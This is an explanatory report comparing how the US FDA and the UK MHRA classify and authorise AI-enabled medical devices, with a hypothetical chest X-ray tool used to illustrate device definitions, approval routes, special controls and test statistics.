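# How the UK and US approve AI medical devices, and the missing good-practice guidance for building them

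## Medical devices, AI software and the two regulators

Some of the software that doctors use to detect, diagnose or treat disease relies on artificial intelligence (AI). US and UK law generally classes software with such a purpose as a medical device, the same category as tongue depressors and pacemakers, and its makers have to meet the same general rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees those rules in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does so in the United Kingdom.

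Lawmakers wrote most of the rules before this kind of AI software existed. In its 2022 response to a public consultation, the British government acknowledged that the device regulations contained few provisions aimed at software or AI (MHRA, *Chapter 10*, on software).

### What a medical device is, and how much scrutiny it gets

Section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action, which would generally make it a drug. Congress has also excluded certain software functions from the definition. The British definition, in *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* (2002),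 is similar and lists software alongside instruments and appliances.

Software can be part of a medical device, like the code that runs a pacemaker, or a device in its own right, like a program that reads X-rays on an ordinary hospital computer. The FDA calls the second kind "software as a medical device", which it uses for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. An AI-enabled device is a medical device of either kind in which at least one function depends on a machine-learning model, a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

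Both definitions depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. British law calls this the "intended purpose", and under *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* the evidence for it comes from the label, the instructions for use and the promotional materials. The American term is "intended use", which covers the device's general function and its "indications for use", meaning the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A manufacturer can make a more specialised claim by adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the labelling, or a salesperson can make it orally, and such a claim can affect how the FDA classifies the product.

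A device's intended purpose and risk determine its risk class, the legal category that sets how much scrutiny it gets before sale. The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes. All devices must meet baseline requirements called general controls. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA finds a new device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. About three quarters of Class I device types are exempt from this review. Another route, called De Novo, exists for novel devices of low to moderate risk. Class III covers devices that support life, are surgically implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Most of these need premarket approval, the most demanding US route.

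Great Britain has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. The National Health Service (NHS) guide *Determining if a technology is a medical device* describes IIa and IIb as medium risk and III as high risk.

The same code can therefore raise different regulatory questions depending on what its maker claims it does. A model that flags worrying X-rays for a radiologist who would read them anyway carries less risk than the same model sold to hospitals as a replacement for the radiologist, because the replacement's mistakes would reach patients without anyone checking them first.

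### Who decides

In the United States, the FDA makes the decision itself. Staff at its Center for Devices and Radiological Health review the manufacturer's application, then clear, classify, approve or refuse the product. "Authorisation" is a convenient word for any of the positive decisions, although their legal tests differ.

In Great Britain, an Approved Body usually checks devices above the lowest class. The MHRA's *Approved bodies for medical devices* describes Approved Bodies as organisations that the MHRA designates to assess manufacturers and their products. They are private, and a manufacturer can apply to any of them. Depending on the class of the device and the route the manufacturer has chosen, an Approved Body may inspect the company's quality system, review the full design file or test samples of the product. It also carries out unannounced audits. If satisfied, it issues a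 certificate, and the manufacturer can then put the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark on the product. Makers of most Class I devices instead declare their own compliance, as the MHRA's *Regulating medical devices in the UK* explains. The MHRA also accepts devices with the European Union's CE mark, so a European body may well have checked a product sold in Britain.

The MHRA acts before and after those checks. It designates the Approved Bodies, audits them and observes their work. It also keeps the register where every device must be listed before it can be sold in Great Britain. The MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market* (2025) states that registration is not accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement. Manufacturers may not claim otherwise or print the agency's logo on their packaging.

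Once a device is in use, the MHRA's powers include inspecting sites, issuing notices that order a company to comply or restrict supply of a product and, as a last resort, recall, according to its *How we enforce medical device regulations*. Breaching the regulations is a criminal offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the EU, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

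### What binds whom

Several layers of documents tell a manufacturer what to do, and they differ a great deal in force.

In both countries, the law on medical devices includes statutes and, one level below them, regulations. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and Parliament passed the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, which lets the MHRA issue enforcement notices. The FDA writes regulations under its Act, and a typical one describes a type of device and assigns it a class. In Britain ministers make the regulations, and the 2002 Regulations contain most of the rules. Nobody may put a device on the British market unless it meets the "essential requirements", a general list covering safety and performance.

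Guidance sets out what a regulator recommends and is not legally binding. The FDA's *Guidances* describes it as the agency's "current thinking" and tells companies that they may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Under the FDA's procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance does not legally bind the agency either. The MHRA attaches a similar warning to its documents. Its *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), about software that listens to speech in the clinic, opens with a notice that readers should not take it as a complete or definitive statement of the law. Guidance still matters in practice because it gives companies a fair idea of what the reviewer expects to see. Draft guidance carries less weight because the regulator has not yet settled its position.

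Standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), rather than the regulators, write consensus standards with industry and other interested parties. Following one is normally voluntary, though the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* notes an exception for standards that the agency has written into a regulation. A voluntary standard can still have a legal effect. If the FDA has formally recognised a standard, a manufacturer can submit a declaration that its device conforms, which may reduce the test documentation the company has to supply. British law gives some standards more weight, because ministers can "designate" them. Under *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, a device that conforms to a designated standard is then presumed to meet the matching essential requirement, unless there are reasonable grounds to suspect otherwise.

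Standards also tend to be specific. *Introductory Provisions Relating to all Medical Devices*, the opening part of the British regulations, requires the technical specifications that ministers can designate to cover the product's characteristics, including its performance, as well as test methods and any production processes that affect those characteristics. An engineer with no connection to the company could check the product against such a document, but not against very general advice, however sensible.

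### How developers build and test a model

To build a machine-learning model for X-rays, developers start with a mathematical function containing many adjustable values, called parameters. They give it X-rays that experts have labelled, known as the training data, and a training procedure gradually changes the parameters until the function's answers match the labels.

A good score on those images proves little, because the model may have learned quirks of that collection. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung, for example, also show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A model can learn to spot the drain, score well, and then miss the untreated patients who most need help. So developers set aside other images, the test data, and use them only to measure the finished model. The two sets have to be fully separate, because having X-rays of the same patient in both will probably make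 the score look better than it should. The test images also need to represent the patients covered by the intended purpose, because a test set full of chest drains would not reveal that a model relies on them.

A model's parameters may stay fixed or change after sale. The manufacturer freezes the parameters of a locked model, so the same X-ray gets the same answer every time until the company releases a new version. Other models could in principle keep learning from patient data during use. More simply, the manufacturer can retrain a locked model periodically and release each result as a new locked version. In both cases, the model in use is no longer the one that was originally tested.

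### A worked example

To make the later questions easier to follow, this report uses an invented tool that flags suspected collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In this hypothetical example, the developers test the tool on 1,000 images, of which 200 show the condition and 800 do not.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the image | 180 | 80 | 260 |
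| Tool passes the image | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the condition that the tool flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that it does not flag, here 720 out of 800, also 90%. Developers report both because it is easy to score highly on one alone. A tool that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

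Neither figure measures how far a radiologist can trust a flag. In the test, 180 of the 260 flags were right, about 69%. But one image in five in the test set showed a collapsed lung, far more than a hospital would see among its routine chest X-rays. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 routine X-rays showed one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would catch 18 of the 20 and also flag 98 of the other 980. Only about one flag in six would be right. The software is the same in both calculations, so to judge the tool a reader needs to know where the test images came from as well as the two percentages.

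### The missing document

In 2021 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada issued ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, puts them under the heading "Principles, not laws (for now)" in *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*. The update log of the MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device* (2023) lists two later sets, on transparency and on planning changes to a model in advance. In January 2025 the FDA issued a much longer draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, with recommendations on design, development and maintenance, and marked it "not for implementation at this time". It is still a draft in December 2026.

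Britain is at an earlier stage. An independent National Commission published its recommendations for regulating AI in healthcare in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The framework that is to follow does not exist yet.

Neither country, then, has a development standard, meaning a final document detailed enough for an outsider to check whether a company properly built and tested an AI device. If the makers of the X-ray tool handed over all their files, a careful outsider would still have to decide alone whether 1,000 test images were enough, how many hospitals they should have come from, and how many radiologists had to agree before an image counted as one of the 200. General device law requires the tool to be safe and to perform as its maker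 claims, but neither that law nor any final AI guidance from either regulator settles those questions for AI devices as a group.

Both countries already assess AI devices under general law, and principles and drafts for AI already exist. The remaining questions are what a settled development standard would add, and how good the evidence is that patients, hospitals or manufacturers are worse off without one.

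## When AI software counts as a medical device

If a company's software doesn't meet the definition of a medical device, the company needs no FDA clearance or Approved Body certificate, and it does not have to show either regulator how it built or tested its model. Both countries start from what the maker intends the software to do, but Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors, if it meets certain conditions. Britain has no equivalent exemption, and the MHRA works mainly from the manufacturer's claims.

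### The American exemption for software that advises doctors

Read literally, section 201(h) would make a device of almost any program that helps a doctor diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress narrowed it through the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some "clinical decision support" software from the definition. The term covers everything from drug-allergy alerts to programs that rank treatments. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, and the maker must intend the software to meet all of them:

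1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
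4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The ban on analysing patterns is hard to apply because, as the FDA accepts, there is a continuum between medical information and a pattern. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. In one of the agency's examples, five successive intervals between heartbeats are enough to count as a pattern.

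Only advice to licensed professionals qualifies, so software that makes medical recommendations to patients or their carers gets no help from this exemption.

Developers have to do the most to meet the requirement that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that they explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. It is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to get worse when a decision is urgent. For that reason, it says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the requirement. A program that detects possible sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device.

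Labelling can determine whether the FDA treats a program as a device. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the written mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling names the intended users and patients. The FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor cannot see which information the program took from the record, what drove its recommendations, or whether the developers kept their development and validation data separate. Fuller labelling could bring the same program within the exemption. The doctor would then have to judge whether the developers had built the model properly, with no development standard to judge it against.

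### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption more narrowly. MedTech Dive reported that the guidance brought software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis or stroke under FDA oversight, after scrutiny of one sepsis tool. The FDA also expected exempt software to offer the doctor several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines recommended a single best option.

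On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that version without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. The four conditions come from the statute and stayed the same, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, but the agency changed how it interprets them. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions, the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could later decide to enforce those requirements without asking Congress.

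The FDA illustrates the concession with pairs of similar programs. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the agency would not oversee it. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device. Another program uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis. It also gets the concession, but a version that analyses the image itself does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers must decide for themselves when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so it is unclear how far the concession extends.

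The FDA also stopped listing urgency among the reasons why software fails the recommendation condition, according to another National Law Review article. This probably matters less than it seems, because software for urgent uses still fails the requirement that doctors can review the basis for its advice. The same article says the agency was loosening positions it had defended a year earlier, when it denied a formal petition about the guidance. On 29 January, the FDA issued a corrected version of the guidance that removed some leftover references to time-critical decisions.

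On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The guidance was about how developers can show that their software works clinically, and the decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### Intended purpose in Great Britain

In British law, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. Qualifying purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating and alleviating disease. Software does not qualify merely because a hospital uses it. A program that only reproduces a medical textbook on a screen is not a device, even if a doctor consults it when making a diagnosis. Whether software qualifies does not depend on the type of technology either, so a language model is not a device merely because it can answer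 medical questions.

In July 2026 the MHRA applied this test to AI scribes, or ambient voice technology, which record a consultation and turn it into notes. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers nine example products, of which four are devices and five are not. A scribe that transcribes or summarises a conversation for the clinician to check is not a device, nor is one that drafts a discharge letter or suggests clinical codes for conditions the speakers explicitly named.

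Two of the nine products have the same function, which is to summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient. One maker describes its product as a way to reduce administrative work. The other says its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and that claim alone makes it a medical device.

A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from regulation if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website or in a sales presentation. In another of the MHRA's examples, a company describes its scribe as administrative and adds a warning about its "insights" feature. But the feature suggests diagnoses and treatments, and the company promotes it in its sales material, so the scribe is a medical device.

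In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the clarity. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently based on how companies market them rather than what they do in clinical practice. This seems a fair criticism, because a summary that leaves out a symptom can mislead the next doctor however the product is marketed. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* were also dismayed, partly because doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

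The MHRA recognises that these products sometimes invent information, but it does not consider that unintended outputs by themselves give a product a new intended purpose. It still expects manufacturers to try to prevent such outputs through design first, and to rely on warnings only as a last resort. Its guidance does not cover products that are not devices, and for those it refers hospitals in England to advice from NHS England.

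In October 2025, NHS England told suppliers of AI scribes that their products needed Class I device status to join its planned registry, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. This was stricter than the MHRA's interpretation, under which a scribe that only summarises does not qualify for that status. When the new guidance came out, NHS England told hospital trusts about it in a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

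What counts as a medical device may change again. The National Commission recommended updating the definition to make clearer when it covers software and AI, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, from the health technology site HTN. The Commission was also concerned that many AI products enter the market as Class I on the manufacturer's own declaration.

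### Six cases near the line

Neither regulator has ruled on all of the products below, so some of the answers are readings of their published guidance.

| Product | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool that flags collapsed lung | Device | Device |
| Scribe that only summarises | Probably not a device | Not a device, unless its maker makes medical claims |
| The same scribe, suggesting a diagnosis | Can be exempt | Device |
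| General chatbot that a doctor consults | Depends on the maker's claims and design | Depends on the maker's claims and design |
| Mental health app | Device if meant to diagnose or treat a condition | Device if meant to diagnose or treat a condition |
| Model that a hospital builds for its own use | Can meet the definition | Can meet the definition, but may never reach the market |

The X-ray tool is the easiest to classify. It analyses a medical image to find disease, so it cannot qualify for the American exemption, however well its makers explain their method. The purpose of the analysis also matters. The FDA says that software analysing retinal images to control entry to a building is not a device. In Britain the X-ray tool is a device because its makers intend it to help detect a disease.

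In the UK, the MHRA's examples directly cover a scribe that only summarises. The US position requires some inference, although the FDA includes patient summaries among the functions that can be exempt. Sound could complicate this, because the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recorded cough as a device that analyses a signal. An ordinary scribe needs only the words, but it would probably become a device if its maker added a feature that looked for illness in the patient's voice.

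Once the scribe suggests a diagnosis, it becomes a device in Britain, even if a clinician reviews every suggestion. If doctors are meant to rely on its estimate of how likely a disease is, the MHRA would put it in Class IIa, which requires a certificate from an Approved Body. In the United States, the FDA's examples of software that doesn't need its review include a program that lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A company could therefore sell a diagnosing scribe in the United States without FDA review, provided that doctors can see the basis for its suggestions and the use is not urgent. A scribe that ordered follow-up tests without asking anyone would be a device in both countries.

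A doctor might ask a general chatbot to diagnose a patient from their symptoms, although the company never offered it for medical use. The MHRA says that such misuse does not in itself create a new intended purpose, but it also tells manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect, given how they have designed and presented the product. If the company advertised the chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid, it would be a medical device.

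In the United States, a company that sold the chatbot for clinical advice could still try to use the decision-support exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it invited doctors to upload X-rays. Even with text alone, it would have to let doctors see which sources an answer relied on and how the reasoning applied to the patient, which is difficult for a model trained on a vast mixture of text. The FDA's decision-support guidance includes no example of a general chatbot.

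Mental health apps usually address patients directly, so the US exemption for advice to professionals does not cover them. An app that offers to treat depression is a device. One that offers help with relaxation may come under the FDA's separate policy on low-risk "general wellness" products, which the agency also revised in January 2026. The UK draws a similar line. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *MHRA – spring updates on the UK medical devices and clinical trials regimes* (2026) summarises the advice that the MHRA published for users of these apps on 27 January 2026. An app that is a medical device needs a UKCA or CE mark, while the MHRA does not regulate wellbeing and lifestyle products. Users may find it hard to tell the two apart, since both could offer much the same conversation under different descriptions.

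Some developers design or market their products to avoid having them regulated as medical devices. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a submission to the US health department, describes companies that avoid explicit medical claims or present their tools as wellness products to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, is more worried about the information doctors lose. According to its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, developers of decision-support software leave out urgent alerts and specific probabilities because those features could make the software a device. Both accounts come from policy submissions, and neither establishes how many products are affected, but they suggest that the boundary influences what companies build as well as how they advertise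 it.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Some large hospitals train models on their own records and use them only on their own patients. Neither country's basic definition of a medical device depends on who wrote the software. A sepsis alarm built by a US university hospital would match the FDA's own example of a device. The MHRA's scribe guidance applies to devices placed on the British market, and a model used only in the hospital that built it has arguably not been placed on any market.

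In October 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposed both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that three experts it interviewed supported the plan.

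Gottlieb had already criticised the FDA's boundary in February 2025, when he argued that device rules had limited what electronic record systems could do because many developers left out analytical features that would trigger a costly and uncertain review (AEI, *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*). He wanted the agency to return to an older reading of the Cures Act that exempted more software, and the January 2026 guidance moved some way towards that reading. Healthcare Dive noted at the time that he was a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI and Illumina, so he may have had a commercial interest in lighter rules.

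Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, disagreed with the general direction, telling RAPS in response to the 2025 article that AI-enabled tools needed more FDA oversight. His objection applies only in part to the October proposal, which came more than a year later and does call for some kind of regulation. The harder question is who would check the hospital's work if it approved its own model.

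A separate regime would also need a way to distinguish a hospital's model from a company's. Leading academic centres increasingly work with technology firms. The centres contribute patient data, clinical expertise and a place to test, and the firms supply the models and computing. If the lighter rules covered these joint products, companies would have a reason to bring their software to market through a hospital partner.

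There is a good argument for giving hospitals a larger role. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, said a widely discussed sepsis model made by the records company Epic showed that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. A hospital that builds its own model can at least test it on the people it will treat, but the results may not hold if it shares the model. If a teaching hospital had built the X-ray tool and tested it on 1,000 of its own images, the tool might keep its 90% sensitivity there but have a lower sensitivity at another hospital with different scanners and patients.

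## How the FDA authorises an AI device

In the United States, any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically falls into Class III, the strictest class, however harmless it may be. It then needs premarket approval until the FDA moves it to a lower class (FDA, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026). The makers of the X-ray tool can keep it out of Class III with a 510(k) or, if nothing similar is on the market, by asking the FDA to create a new type through a De Novo request.

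### 510(k) clearance

The manufacturer first chooses a "predicate", a legally marketed device that does not itself need premarket approval, and then argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Under section 513(i) of the Act, the two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technological characteristics, the new device passes. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

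Suppose the makers of the X-ray tool say that it marks a suspected collapsed lung for a radiologist, who still reads every image. A possible predicate is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The FDA cleared it in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), and its listed findings include collapsed lung (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The two tools' intended uses are similar. If the makers claimed instead that their tool could read X-rays without a radiologist, the intended use would be different and the FDA would probably find the tool not substantially equivalent.

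The technology can differ more. DeepHealth built its software on a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. The X-ray tool might use a much smaller model trained only to find collapsed lungs. But both products can miss a collapsed lung or flag a healthy lung, so the safety questions are much the same, and the makers can answer them with test results.

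The FDA therefore judges the tool against another product rather than a fixed level of accuracy. The manufacturer picks that product, so it has a reason to choose one whose results it can match.

### De Novo classification

If there is no suitable predicate, the company can send the FDA a De Novo request straight away. It can also submit a 510(k) first, receive a Class III decision and then make the request. In either case, the FDA has 120 days by law to classify the device by written order. The agency can put the device in Class II if general controls alone cannot provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but it knows enough about the risks to write special controls that, together with the general ones, can.

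The FDA can take longer than 120 days to decide. It received a request from Caption Health, whose software measures how well the heart pumps blood, on 28 September 2022 and granted it 149 calendar days later, on 24 February 2023. That period may include time the company spent answering the agency's questions.

A De Novo decision also helps competitors, because the new device can serve as a predicate. The next company with a similar product can use a 510(k) instead of making its own De Novo request.

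### Premarket approval

Premarket approval requires the manufacturer to show that its device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials rather than by comparison with a predicate. The FDA usually inspects the company's quality system before it decides.

Some software that now goes through 510(k) used to need this approval. Medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on scans for a doctor to check, were in Class III until January 2020, when the FDA moved them to Class II (*Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, 2020). The order covers software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, and for lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*). In March 2026 the FDA (2026) made the same change for optical and electrical devices that help detect melanoma. As the agency learns more about a type of device,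 it can replace individual approval with special controls, so the number of AI products that need the most demanding review tends to shrink.

### How many devices have taken each route

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. It had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

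Of the 1,016 devices on an earlier version of the list, 96.5% came through 510(k), about 3% through De Novo and less than 1% through premarket approval. Radiology devices made up 76% of the list then, as they do now, so the split between routes is probably similar. If it is, about 1,560 of the current entries are 510(k) clearances.

The total is approximate. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, notes that the FDA does not call its list comprehensive. The agency identifies devices partly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries, so it may miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. The list also counts authorisations, so a product with several can appear more than once.

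### Special controls for one type of device

Special controls are the closest thing in American law to binding requirements for AI. Capsule endoscopy is a good example. The patient swallows a pill containing a camera, which films the small bowel as it passes through, and a doctor then searches the long video for lesions. NaviCam ProScan, made by the Chinese company Ankon Technologies, marks the images that seem to show lesions.

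Ankon found no predicate and made a De Novo request in April 2023. The FDA granted it that December, 242 days later, and created a new device type called "gastrointestinal capsule endoscopy analysis software device". On 30 November 2026 the agency published the order adding this type and its controls to the Code of Federal Regulations, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). By then the classification had applied for almost three years.

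The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan* sets out the special controls. The manufacturer must validate its software on patients representative of those it is meant for, using data from sites that did not supply the training data. It must justify how it decided which patients really had lesions, report results by subgroup and study site, and test the algorithm without a clinician involved. The labelling must warn doctors not to rely too heavily on the software. The manufacturer must also collect performance data after sale, unless the FDA decides this is unnecessary.

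A company cannot ignore these controls, because a device that does not comply with them falls outside the type and returns to Class III.

These controls apply only to that type. Software that detects gut lesions during a live endoscopy belongs to another type with its own order, published in the Federal Register as *Medical Devices; Gastroenterology-Urology Devices; Classification of the Gastrointestinal Lesion Software Detection System* (2023). Caption Health's heart software also has its own type, and comparing its controls with those for capsule software shows how much the requirements can vary.

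| | Capsule endoscopy software | Machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Representative patients, from sites not used in training | Independent of the training data, with sufficient cases from important subgroups |
| Training data | Protocol must explain how experts established the right answers | Detailed description, including how people labelled the images |
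| Results | Statistical analysis for patients, lesions or images, as relevant | Objective measures, with confidence intervals for subgroups |
| After sale | Performance data, unless the FDA waives the requirement | Labelling that describes changes made under a plan the FDA has authorised |
| Minimum number of cases | None | None |
| Minimum accuracy | None | None |

Only the controls for capsule software explicitly require test data from other sites. A maker of the measurement software could arguably train and test on different patients from the same hospitals and still call the test set independent. The medical reason for testing at other sites is much the same for both products, so the difference probably exists partly because the FDA wrote each set of controls for a particular application.

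The X-ray tool comes under neither set. It would most likely count as a medical image analyser, which has special controls of its own.

### What the FDA accepted for ProScan

The controls leave room for judgement, and the FDA used it when it reviewed ProScan. Ankon collected videos from 2,642 patients at eight institutions in China, then trained the lesion detector on 1,476 of them and tested it on 218 others. Three gastroenterologists labelled the images, and two more experts settled disagreements.

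The software flagged 127 of the 129 test patients whom the experts considered abnormal, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 56 of the 89 normal patients, so its specificity was only 37%. But when Ankon counted individual images instead of patients, the specificity was 97.5%.

Both figures are correct. The analysis counted a patient as positive if the software flagged even one of that patient's many images. If mistakes were independent, a program with a specificity of 97.5% for each image would get through 40 normal images without a false flag only about 36% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, because neighbouring images look alike, but the same software can still look excellent or poor depending on whether a company counts images or patients. This is partly why the special controls require several measures.

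Ankon also submitted a clinical study with 133 patients from seven European countries. Doctors first read each video without AI, and a doctor at another centre then read it with ProScan. An expert board decided that 105 patients had significant lesions. Doctors working alone found 83 of them, and doctors using ProScan found 98. Neither group wrongly reported a lesion. Average reading time fell from almost 34 minutes to less than four.

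The results are impressive, but the study had limits. All 22 readers were experienced, each with more than 500 earlier readings, so a novice might rely on the software more. Five of the readers also sat on the board that decided the right answers. Most importantly, the study did not record how ProScan performed on its own. The 98% and 37% figures came from the same eight institutions that supplied the training data, and the application included none from anywhere else.

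The FDA acknowledged this gap and required a study to fill it after the software went on sale. It also noted that one study was entirely European and the other entirely Asian, and that it could not tell how well the software would handle differences between populations. It still concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, because ProScan had cut reading time without doing worse than standard reading. This seems a reasonable decision for software that helps a specialist read faster, though a doctor who finishes in four minutes may miss details in the film.

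In March 2026 the FDA cleared another device of the new type, Deep Capsule, from the Portuguese company Digestaid. It had received the 510(k) submission a year earlier. Deep Capsule works with capsules from other manufacturers. Innolitics' *K250655*, a copy of the clearance file, gives a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 84.9% for individual images. ProScan's figures were 95.1% and 97.5%, but the two companies used different images, so the gap in specificity may come from the test sets as much as from the software. The controls do not require companies to test on the same images.

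### Taking the X-ray tool through a 510(k)

The X-ray tool has an advantage over most AI devices because the FDA has final guidance on its kind of product. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) contains recommendations for 510(k)s on software that helps doctors find abnormalities in radiology images. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI devices in general.

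#### Software documentation

Makers first have to show that they engineered the software properly. Ankon submitted a description of the software, a hazard analysis, the requirements and design specifications, test records and a list of known bugs it had not fixed. It also submitted a traceability document, which links each requirement to the design and the tests that cover it. For cybersecurity, it provided a threat model, which describes how an attacker might interfere with the product, and a plan for updates.

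For the X-ray tool, one hazard might be that the program flags the wrong patient's image. The makers would describe the hazard, write a requirement to prevent it and show that the program passed a test of that requirement. This is familiar software engineering, and a reviewer can check it without knowing anything about machine learning. But the test provides no evidence that the model can recognise a collapsed lung. In its review of ProScan, the FDA noted that the software testing was not part of the evaluation of the AI's performance.

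#### Testing the model alone

The makers next run the finished model on images that were not used to develop it and compare its answers with those of experts. In the report's example, the tool flags 180 of 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. It might have flagged 175 or 184 of a different 200 such X-rays, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty.

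The usual first approximation multiplies the standard error, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200, or about 0.021, by 1.96. This gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%. The method is less reliable when the result is close to 100%. The Wilson method corrects for that and gives about 85% to 93%. If the makers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the tool's true sensitivity.

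Out of 1,000 people with a collapsed lung, a tool would miss 70 if its sensitivity were at the top of the interval, 93%, and 150 if it were at the bottom, 85%. Specificity is less uncertain, with an interval of about 88% to 92%, because the test set has 800 healthy images.

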